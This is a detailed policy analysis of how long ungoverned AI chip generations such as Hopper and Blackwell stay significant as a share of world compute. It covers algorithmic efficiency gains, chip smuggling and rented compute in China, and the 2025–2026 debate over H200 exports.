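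| IFP, 2025 | GB200 and H200 | none to 1.7 times per dollar for many tasks, 2.5 to 5 for large mixture-of-experts models |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | Blackwell racks and H100 | 9.7 to 65 times per dollar |
| Epoch AI's index, 2026 | GB300 and H200 | 8 times per GPU, in theory |
| Nvidia, 2026 | GB300 and H200 | up to 10 times cheaper per token in agentic coding |

A B300 rented for less than twice as much as an H200 in late November, so Epoch AI's eightfold advantage per GPU is more than fourfold per dollar. Most of this evidence fits a Blackwell advantage of about four to ten times per dollar for large models at ordinary speeds. IFP's near-parity figure does not hold for that work, although its range of 2.5 to 5 is close. The ratios above 50 matter only to operators who sell very fast answers.

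The next generation's gain may be smaller. iXBT reports that, in Epoch AI's model, Rubin has about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300 per GPU, compared with the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300. Nvidia claims up to 30 times more per megawatt for Rubin at 160 tokens a second per user, which is again a best case at high speed. If Epoch AI's estimate is closer, Blackwell will fall behind its successor in agentic inference more slowly than Hopper did, and an ungoverned Blackwell generation would stay useful for longer.

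### Work that does not need the newest chips

Much AI work doesn't involve giant models or very fast answers. IFP's industry contacts saw little or no penalty from Hopper's eight-GPU links when running dense models, which use all their weights for every token, or small mixture-of-experts models. *DumpsterCluster* ran a dense model on second-hand V100s.

Older accelerators are also steadily used for research. Air Street Press counts which chips AI papers mention and projects full-year figures from the papers published by June. The A100 is still the most cited in 2026, with about 15,300 mentions, almost the same as in 2025. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than doubled, to about 9,800, while Blackwell had about 900. Mentions of the V100 fell 34%, and the K80 has almost disappeared. Academics have smaller budgets than companies, so the count is weak evidence about leading laboratories. It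 suggests that a generation stays a normal research tool for at least six years and then declines over several more.

Safety researchers run experiments on older accelerators, but a group trying to adapt an openly released model for harm could use them too. The chips' usefulness to that group depends on how capable a model they can run or retrain, which improves every year.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

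Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Patel and colleagues measured one example, multi-token prediction. The model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks all the guesses in one pass, so it doesn't have to read its weights from memory for each token. On DeepSeek R1, this cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057, more than a fourfold gain on the same chips, without a significant loss of accuracy. The technique works only if the developer built it into the model during training.

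The total effect is hard to measure because public estimates track prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to score at least 81.25% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its data begin only in 2023. Earlier Epoch AI work found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and performance level. That range is too wide for any single rate to be safe for planning.

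Prices also fall for reasons that do not help the owner of old chips, such as new hardware. If Blackwell gives four to ten times as much inference per dollar as Hopper, and the two are about two years apart, hardware accounts for a factor of two to three a year. Dividing the 13-fold annual drop by that leaves a factor of roughly four to six for better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins. This estimate is crude and covers only running models. Gains in training may be larger or smaller.

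Some evidence suggests that efficiency has mattered a great deal recently. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The post also reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored much the same on OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text after their initial training. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. OpenAI acknowledges that the test data were limited, and those later stages also need a lot of computing. But if the conclusion is right, a developer could have built much better models without a much larger initial training run.

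At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, the smuggled cluster of about 5,000 H100s would need about four years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train Grok 4. The table shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model later, if better algorithms cut the necessary computation by a constant factor each year. The factors are assumptions, and the table ignores chip failures.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | After 2 years | After 3 years |
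|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 5 months | 8 weeks |
| 5-fold | 8 weeks | 12 days |

The cluster catches up with the Grok 4 of 2025 but not with the frontier, because leading laboratories can use the same algorithms, often before anyone else, and also keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the old cluster can do three times as much useful work, while a laboratory growing at OpenAI's rate can do twelve times as much. The ratio between the two grows fourfold a year however fast algorithms improve, so after three years it is 64 times what it was at the start.

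New methods also tend to suit new hardware. Patel and colleagues report that the leading laboratories all combine FP4, separate prefill and decode, and experts spread over many GPUs. Hopper cannot calculate in FP4 and has only eight GPUs on its fast links. Hopper's software is also mature. In one of their DeepSeek R1 tests, the H200's speed did not change in four months, while the B200's output per GPU doubled at some speeds. The H200 was already close to its theoretical limit in that test, though Hopper still improved on a smaller model, GPT-OSS. Huang's argument that software updates keep old chips valuable is therefore strongest while a generation is young.

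Even so, the most capable model that a fixed set of chips can train or run improves for as long as the chips last. Rules based on operation counts don't account for this improvement. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, produces a better model each year, so a cluster that stays just under the limit could eventually train models as capable as those that were well above it when the EU set it. For a government worried about a particular ability, such as help with making a weapon, ungoverned chips could become more dangerous as they age, even as they fall further behind the frontier.

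## How fast does a generation's share of world compute shrink?

Better algorithms let a fixed stock of old chips do more useful work each year, but the stock's share of the world's computing power shrinks as companies buy new chips. Volta went from nearly all of Nvidia's AI computing power to 2% in under five years. Owners retired some Volta chips, but the share fell mostly because newer chips were added.

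### The record for Volta and Ampere

Epoch AI has estimated each generation's share of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips for every quarter through the end of 2024.

| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 96% | none | none |
| Mid-2021 | 50% | 49% | none |
| Late 2022 | 12% | 87% | under 1% |
| Late 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| Late 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

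The combined peak performance of all Volta chips rose from 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second in early 2020 to 8.1 × 10^19 in late 2024, while Nvidia's total computing power grew about 60-fold.

Volta's share of world compute halved during 2023, from 12% to 6%. The estimates appear to allow for some chips being retired, because Volta's total computing power fell by about a quarter that year. If every Volta chip had stayed in the count, its share would still have fallen to about 8%.

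Epoch AI concludes that a generation tends to drop below half of Nvidia's total compute about four years after its introduction. Volta, launched in May 2017, reached half in the spring of 2021, and Ampere, launched in May 2020, fell to 47% in early 2024. Those four years include the period when sales of the generation were still rising, so for an ungoverned generation it is more useful to know how fast the share falls once sales stop.

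The total computing power of Volta chips stopped growing in early 2021, when they made up 63% of Nvidia's computing power. Their share fell to 26% after one year, 11% after two and 4% after three, so they kept roughly two-fifths of their share each year. Ampere's total levelled off in the spring of 2023, and its share fell from 82% then to 38% a year later.

The Ampere figures are less certain than Volta's. Epoch AI's newer, separate sales estimates put Ampere at only about 7% of Nvidia's computing power at the end of 2024. These estimates exclude chips sold before 2022, which explains part of the gap with the table but probably not all of it. If the newer estimates are more accurate, Ampere's share shrank faster than the table shows.

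### Hopper and Blackwell

The newer estimates, the AI Chip Sales data, also cover Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they can give shares of something close to world compute. The table adds up the quarterly figures that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. The last row is rougher. It multiplies the mid-2025 total by the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power that Epoch AI found over the following year, and uses its estimate that Blackwell then supplied half the total.

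| Date | World total (H100e sold) | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3.6 million | 64% | none |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 56% | 7% |
| Mid-2025 | 12.6 million | 36% | 27% |
| End of September 2025 | 16.5 million | 28% | 35% |
| Mid-2026 | about 33 million | about 14% | about 50% |

Hopper's share of world compute halved between the end of 2024 and September 2025, although Nvidia sold Hopper chips equivalent to another 760,000 H100s in those nine months. Hopper fell below half of Nvidia's own total in the third quarter of 2025, about three and a half years after its launch, slightly faster than the four-year pattern. Spending on the H100 and H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

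The mid-2026 figure for Hopper assumes that Nvidia sold few Hopper chips that year. Nvidia did sell some H200s to China under licence, and every 100,000 of them would add about 0.3 percentage points to Hopper's share.

Two disclosures by chip companies suggest how far off the shares could be. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Huang put Nvidia's shipments outside China through October 2025 at 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and about 2.5 million. Using Huang's counts would lower Hopper's share at the end of September 2025 to about 25% and raise Blackwell's to about 40%. Amazon later disclosed that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, not the 2.5 million Epoch AI had first estimated, and this correction raises Hopper's share by about one percentage point. Neither disclosure changes the direction or approximate speed of the fall.

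Epoch AI argues that counting retired chips hardly changes these totals because sales are growing so fast, and the evidence on failures supports this. If Hopper had lost 3% of its chips a year, its share in September 2025 would have been about 27% instead of 28%.

The delay between sale and installation makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that about 12 to 16 million of it may have been running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. Hopper made up about 23% of the compute sold. Since nearly all of the uninstalled chips were newer, Hopper was probably between 28% and 36% of the compute running. A government that relies on sales figures will therefore conclude a few months too early that an old generation's share has shrunk.

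### A model of the share

One formula covers both the years when a generation is on sale and the years afterwards:

share next year = (old stock that survives + new chips of the same generation) ÷ total stock next year

Hopper, for example, made up 36% of world compute in mid-2025. There were 2.3 million H100e of Hopper chips in mid-2024, and Nvidia sold another 2.2 million H100e over the following year, bringing Hopper's total to 4.5 million of the world's 12.6 million H100e.

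If every Hopper chip sold that year had instead been a governed chip of equal power, the ungoverned share would have been 2.3 ÷ 12.6, or 18%. So that year's sales accounted for half of Hopper's share. If 3% of the old stock had failed, the share would have changed by half a percentage point.

While a generation is on sale, its share of world compute moves toward its share of new compute. A generation that supplies half of all new compute will drift toward half of the total, whether it started above or below that. Once sales stop, its share falls at the rate the total grows.

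### What makes the total grow

The world's stock of compute grows because companies spend money on chips and because each dollar buys more computing than it used to. Treating these separately helps because spending could stall while chips keep improving.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Its figures for individual chips suggest that this rate is not unique to the current boom. The GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years.

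Price-performance improves in bursts. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were still purchasing Hopper, and then about 100% a year as they switched to Blackwell. If the compromise comes early in a generation's life, the maker would put new keys on chips of the same design and keep selling them, so price-performance might barely improve until the next generation arrived. In that case, the ungoverned share would shrink only as fast as spending on new chips diluted it.

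The 49% figure and the world totals use different units. For price-performance, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, while world compute in H100e counts only 8-bit operations. The two measures agree for most chips, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The GB300 is an exception because it runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Epoch AI's figure for it matches the FP4 rating. A dollar spent on a GB300 buys 2.3 times as much compute as a dollar spent on an H100 by Epoch AI's measure, but only about 1.5 times as much in 8-bit operations.

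How the GB300 is counted affects the average because it took more than half of chip spending by the end of 2025. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 40% a year on the bit-normalized measure, or about 30% if the GB300 is counted in 8-bit operations. Epoch AI also uses a rate of about 30% in its discussion of future growth. An estimate of the ungoverned share in H100e should therefore allow for rates from 30% to 49%.

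The best public guide to spending is capital expenditure at the hyperscalers, which has been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Combined with price-performance growth of 49% a year, that multiplies the compute added each year by 2.5, which matches the growth rate Epoch AI finds. If price-performance grows by 30% a year instead, the multiplier is 2.2. In both cases, spending accounts for more than half of the growth. That makes the forecast fragile, because companies can cut their budgets within a quarter, whereas improvements in chip design are under way years before the chips go on sale.

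### If the generation stops shipping at once

Suppose world compute totals 100 units on the day a maker stops selling an ungoverned generation, and that generation makes up 40 of them. The total had been growing 2.5-fold a year, so companies added 60 units in the past year. The table shows the ungoverned share in later years if none of the chips fail.

| What happens to new purchases | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
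|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 16% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Spending stays flat, price-performance rises 49% a year | 21% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Yearly additions of compute stay flat | 25% | 18% | 14% | 12% |

If growth continues, the total reaches 250 units after a year, and the share is 40 ÷ 250, or 16%. If spending is flat, the same money buys 49% more compute, so companies add about 89 units in the first year and the share is 40 ÷ 189, or 21%. If additions are flat, companies add another 60 units every year.

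If chips kept improving at 49% a year, annual additions of compute would stay flat only if spending fell by about a third every year. Additions could also stay flat if spending held steady during a long gap between chip generations. A collapse in AI investment on the scale Burry expects could keep additions roughly flat for a year or two, though four years would be unusual.

Continued 2.5-fold growth is hard to sustain because spending that grows 70% a year multiplies by more than eight in four years. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, which it puts at almost 1% of world economic output. Eight times that would be about 8% of today's output. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

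A more likely path combines the two. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year for two years and spending then levels off, the share is 16%, 6%, 3% and 2% after one, two, three and four years. These shares are almost the same as under uninterrupted growth, because most of the decline happens in the first two years. A slowdown therefore matters much more if it comes soon after the last sale than if it comes three years later.

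Uncertainty about price-performance matters less. In the flat-spending case, Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% gives a share of 6% to 4% after four years. The 30% rate, which fits 8-bit operations better, gives 7%.

Governments could use the model to estimate how long the ungoverned share would take to fall below a tolerable level. Suppose the parties to a compute treaty would accept 5% of world compute outside their monitoring. If the ungoverned share started at 40%, they would wait a little over two years if growth continued, about four years if spending went flat, and nearly twelve years if yearly additions stayed flat.

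Retirement would determine the outcome only in the twelve-year case, because few chips are likely to run that long. Over shorter periods it has little effect. If the ungoverned chips failed at 9% a year, the pessimistic rate from the Llama 3 figures, their share after four years would be 8% instead of 12% with flat additions, and 0.7% instead of 1.0% with continued growth.

These shares are measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). An old generation's share of world capacity for agentic inference would shrink even faster, because that capacity has grown much faster than 8-bit computing power.

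### If the generation keeps shipping

The maker may keep selling the generation for a while after a leak, because it may not know about the leak or may need months to change the key in production. A generation designed without controls will also stay on sale until the maker replaces it.

Suppose the compromised generation still makes up half of all new compute in the first year. That is realistic for a leading design, since Blackwell supplied about 58% of the H100e sold in the third quarter of 2025. The world's stock grows from 100 to 250 units, and 75 of the 150 new units are ungoverned. With the original 40, that makes 115 ungoverned units, so their share rises from 40% to 46% even though the total stock has grown 2.5-fold.

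The table extends the calculation to other delays, with the total growing 2.5-fold a year throughout.

| Sales continue for | Ungoverned stock when sales end, compared with the day of the compromise | Share when sales end | Share four years after the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 1.0 times | 40% | 1.0% |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 44% | 1.8% |
| 12 months | 2.9 times | 46% | 2.9% |
| 24 months | 7.6 times | 48% | 7.7% |

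Each extra year of sales delays the decline in a generation's share of world compute by a little more than a year. It also nearly triples the ungoverned stock, which stays larger for as long as the chips last, regardless of its share.

Retiring chips cannot easily offset continued sales. If sales continued for twelve months after the compromise, owners would have to switch off 65% of the ungoverned chips to bring the stock back to what it would have been if sales had stopped that day. Even if 9% of the chips failed each year, failures would take more than eleven years to remove that many. A government could try to buy the chips back, but preventing their sale would cost it far less. The date of the last shipment therefore affects the generation's share of world compute more than any other date.

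Nvidia had sold about 1.0 million H100e of Hopper chips by the end of 2023 and 4.6 million by September 2025. Suppose Hopper had carried controls and its root key had leaked in December 2023. If Nvidia had immediately switched to a new key for every chip it sold afterwards, only 1.0 million H100e would have been ungoverned, or about 3% of the world total in mid-2026. If Nvidia had never discovered the leak, the share would have been about 14%.

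Chips that have been sold but not yet installed are a partial exception. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about installation delays, they may have totaled 4 to 8 million H100e at the end of 2025. Many would have been in warehouses or on their way to a few large buyers, so a maker could have exchanged them more easily than chips in running clusters.

### How fast the total is growing now

On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. By its estimate, growth was about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

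Epoch AI's earlier estimate, fitted to all quarters from 2022, was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, the generation with a 40% share would have fallen to 12% in one year and under 4% in two. The newer rate gives 16% and 6%, so the share takes two years to reach 6% instead of about a year and a half.

These rates describe the chips sold each quarter, not the total stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, though it can grow faster or slower for a time. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, already close to the rate for sales.

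Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between Nvidia generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Sales of other chips have not shown the same lull. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, measured in H100e, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

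### What could slow it

Money is the most obvious limit on compute growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep increasing their spending. They could do this for some time, but lenders and shareholders would have more influence over how fast the stock of compute grows.

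Electricity is another constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware. A single site that size would draw several times as much power as the largest AI data centers of 2026. Developers may avoid building one by spreading work across many sites, but total demand for power would still have to keep rising.

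Chip prices could also rise. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025 and uses a single price for most chips, so it does not reflect the 2026 memory shortage. If buyers pay more for the same chip, flat spending adds less compute than in the table above.

When growth in world compute slows, the effect on an ungoverned generation's share depends partly on the cause. A shortage of chips or memory keeps the share up both because the total grows slowly and because owners hold on to old hardware. A power shortage also slows the total's growth, but it can push old chips out of large data centers.

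Even if spending stayed flat, a generation's share of world compute would keep shrinking. Epoch AI points out that the stock can keep growing for years on a constant budget because companies keep adding chips and the chips keep improving. For an ungoverned generation that has stopped shipping, a spending freeze would delay the fall from 40% to 5% by less than two years.

### Blackwell's likely path

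Blackwell is the largest generation in the world's stock of compute, and it has no means of enforcing a licence if Nvidia's statement about kill switches is true. Suppose it makes up half of new compute until Rubin and other chips replace it in mid-2027. Its share of the stock would then still be about half.

| Date | If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | If spending goes flat in mid-2027 |
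|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-2028 | 20% | 26% |
| Mid-2029 | 8% | 16% |
| Mid-2030 | 3% | 10% |

The flat-spending column uses the 49% rate for price-performance. By mid-2030, more than six years after launch and three years after its last large sales, Blackwell would have between 3% and 10% of world compute. Nvidia sold the H100 and H200 in volume for more than two years. If it did the same with Blackwell, until mid-2028, Blackwell would fall to each of those shares about a year later.

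Those shares would represent many more chips than the shares of any earlier generation. If the world total is about 33 million H100e in mid-2026, Blackwell's stock would reach about 41 million H100e by mid-2027, nearly nine times all the Hopper compute Nvidia sold.

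## Does it matter who holds the old chips?

By mid-2030, Blackwell may make up only 3% to 10% of world compute. But many separate owners hold those chips, and governments usually worry about what one owner can do. A generation that is a small share of world compute can still be a large share of one country's or company's.

### A small share of the world can be a large share of one country

Smuggled chips in China are the best documented example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought into China about 660,000 H100e of restricted Nvidia chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of world compute but about a third of China's. At the top of the interval, the smuggled chips would be about 8% of world compute and more than half of China's.

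Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers selling such chips in China by how many each probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000. Both estimates depend on guesses about unobserved diversion. Epoch AI assumes, for instance, that only about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar.

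SemiAnalysis has a higher figure, claiming in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the power use assumed earlier, that would be about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were Hopper, or 1.8 million if all were Blackwell.

A small diverted fraction of a generation can also make a large cluster. Suppose an ungoverned generation totals 6 million H100e, or 5% of a world total of 120 million. A buyer who obtained 2% of that generation would have 120,000 H100e, or 0.1% of world compute. That cluster would be larger than Colossus 1 was in September 2024, when it was the largest in the world. At a third of peak speed, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 73 days. It would probably also be about 50% larger than Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of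 AI* puts at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Two percent is not an extreme assumption, since Epoch AI's central figures imply that smugglers had taken roughly 280,000 Hopper chips into China by the end of 2025, about 6% of all the Hopper compute Nvidia had sold. But those chips went to many buyers. Anyone who wanted 120,000 of them in one cluster would need about 170 megawatts of power and a lot of networking equipment. A private group would struggle to hide such a site, but a government that built one on its own territory would only have to hide it from foreigners.

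### What a falling share does limit

If world compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a buyer with 0.1% of it will have less than 0.02% two years later. That buyer could still train a model, but could not serve hundreds of millions of users or run as many experiments as a leading laboratory.

How much it matters who holds the old chips depends on how closely AI ability tracks computing power, and Chinese developers' record suggests that the link is loose. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. IFP attributes part of this to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also expects the gap between models to be narrower than the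 gap in compute, but notes that even a copied or stolen model takes compute to deploy at scale. Having less compute therefore seems to limit how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best model is. Consistent with this, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though this may also be because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away.

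Relative capacity is the right measure when the harm comes from losing a contest, such as when one country's laboratories overtake another's, two armed forces run AI systems against each other, or a cloud company loses its customers to a foreign competitor. It also affects how much the leaders can slow down without losing their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer. A falling share is therefore good news for a government that wants a lead, but there is no agreed share at which it could stop worrying.

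Absolute capacity is the right measure for tasks that need a fixed amount of computing, such as removing the safeguards from an openly released model, running a stolen model to attack poorly defended networks, or monitoring a country's own population. Better algorithms reduce that amount, so the 120,000 H100e are at least as dangerous after two years as at the start.

A treaty that limits compute is harder to classify. Suppose 5% of world compute is ungoverned and the parties agree to use only a tenth of the other 95% for training. The permitted training capacity is then 9.5% of world compute, and someone who secretly trained on all the ungoverned chips would have more than half as much. The tighter the treaty, the more a given ungoverned stock matters, so a 5% share that looks harmless under today's rules might be intolerable under a strict treaty.

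### Who owns the world's AI chips

A few large companies are the first owners of most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of world compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, including nearly 4 million in its own TPUs. The rest of the world's compute, outside these five companies, belongs to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, AI developers that buy their own chips, Chinese companies, other businesses and research laboratories. Government-backed projects to build national computing power made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects.

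These figures credit rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer, so they count OpenAI and Anthropic as owning almost none of the compute they use. This makes sense for an ungoverned generation because a server's owner can normally load firmware onto it and a renter usually cannot, so a leaked root key helps owners more. The owner can also check who the customers are and cut them off. As long as the five companies hold most of a generation, a government with authority over them can replace some of the lost control by regulating them. All five are American, so this option is mainly open to the US government.

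Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centers, so if the controls on a TPU generation failed, the chips would probably spread more slowly than Nvidia's, which are on sale to thousands of buyers from the start. That could change, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published figures for China range from 5% to over 10% because they count different things.

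| Estimate | China's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025 | Chips that mainland companies bought through official channels, and Huawei's chips |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | about 3% at the end of 2025 | Restricted Nvidia chips that smugglers took into China |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | about 10% of compute since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, from customs records and Chinese production |
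| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million H100e | Chinese-made, imported and smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |

The first estimate classifies chips by their owner's nationality and the third by their location, so an American company's data center in Ireland counts as American in the ownership data and Irish in the import data. The import data put 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 in the United States.

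Adding the smuggled chips to the 5% gives 8% or 9%, which closes most of the gap between the first and third estimates. Customs records may also capture some smuggling, because Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports from the import data that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, since many of its chips are weaker. Counting chips instead of computing power would therefore make China's share look nearly twice as large.

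China's ownership and import figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but IFP's total includes them. IFP puts this rented compute at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk estimates that it is about a fifth of the compute China uses, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and remotely used chips together are probably almost half of China's AI compute. A customs inspection that found no ungoverned chips in a country would therefore reveal little about how many its companies were using.

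The United States began to restrict this renting in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. This is a low limit on absolute capacity, since 760 H100s running at a third of peak speed would take almost eight months to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold. The rule covers Hopper as well as Blackwell, so the American government evidently still considers Hopper worth controlling more than four and a half years after its launch.

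ChinaTalk also calculated that, by the end of 2028, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China by a little over a month in reaching a given level of frontier compute. Enforcement is uncertain because the rule exempts systems that only recommend content and, for now, does not cover data centers inside the United States.

### The argument over selling H200s to China

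Governments have rarely had to judge how much an older chip generation matters, but the United States did when it considered whether to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. The administration had refused to allow sales of a Blackwell chip. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes as two generations behind Rubin.

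IFP had estimated how such sales would change America's lead in AI compute produced during 2026, measured as the American amount divided by the Chinese amount.

| | Blackwell used only in FP8 | Blackwell's FP4 speed fully used |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

IFP's summary gives the range for unrestricted sales as 1.2 to 6.7, while the lowest figure in the body of the report is 1.3. The body also labels both of its ranges for unrestricted sales as assuming FP4 use. The lower range must be for FP8, because the H200 cannot calculate in FP4, so FP4 use widens the American lead. In either version, IFP expected unrestricted sales to remove most of the lead.

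Not all of that reduction comes from the H200. The estimates with sales assume that China also smuggles in some Blackwell chips, while the 21 to 49 times figure assumes no smuggling. The comparison also covers only one year's production, so it leaves out America's existing stock, which would have kept its total compute further ahead.

IFP based its case on the chips China could get otherwise. The H200 had about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth. IFP expected China's chip output in 2026 to be only 1% to 2% of America's, so imported H200s would add to Chinese compute instead of replacing domestic chips. It also warned that the H200 and Blackwell use the same type of memory, so making more of one could mean making fewer of the other.

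Huang argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. IFP doubted that sales would slow Huawei, since Beijing could require state bodies to buy Chinese chips whatever Washington did. To protect American supply, the department's January 2026 rule prohibited exports that would reduce the capacity available to American customers and limited shipments to China to half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to pass checks, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied.

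Deliveries were much smaller than the approvals suggested. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies, but shipments were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

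Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 H200s, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in that quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, then standing in for Huang as chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

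IFP's forecast for unrestricted sales was therefore never tested. Banyan Hill reports that America's share of newly supplied compute rose from about 72% in 2025 to 78% in the first half of 2026. IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because Beijing had not restricted them, but Beijing later did. The companies wanted the chips, however. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk estimates that these would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented pool. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

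The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong provide less than 2% of world compute in mid-2026. If they entered mainland China, they would add about half as much compute as Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. An American laboratory would treat the same chips as spare capacity. The strategic value of an older generation therefore depends less on how many generations have followed it than on the best alternative its holder can buy.

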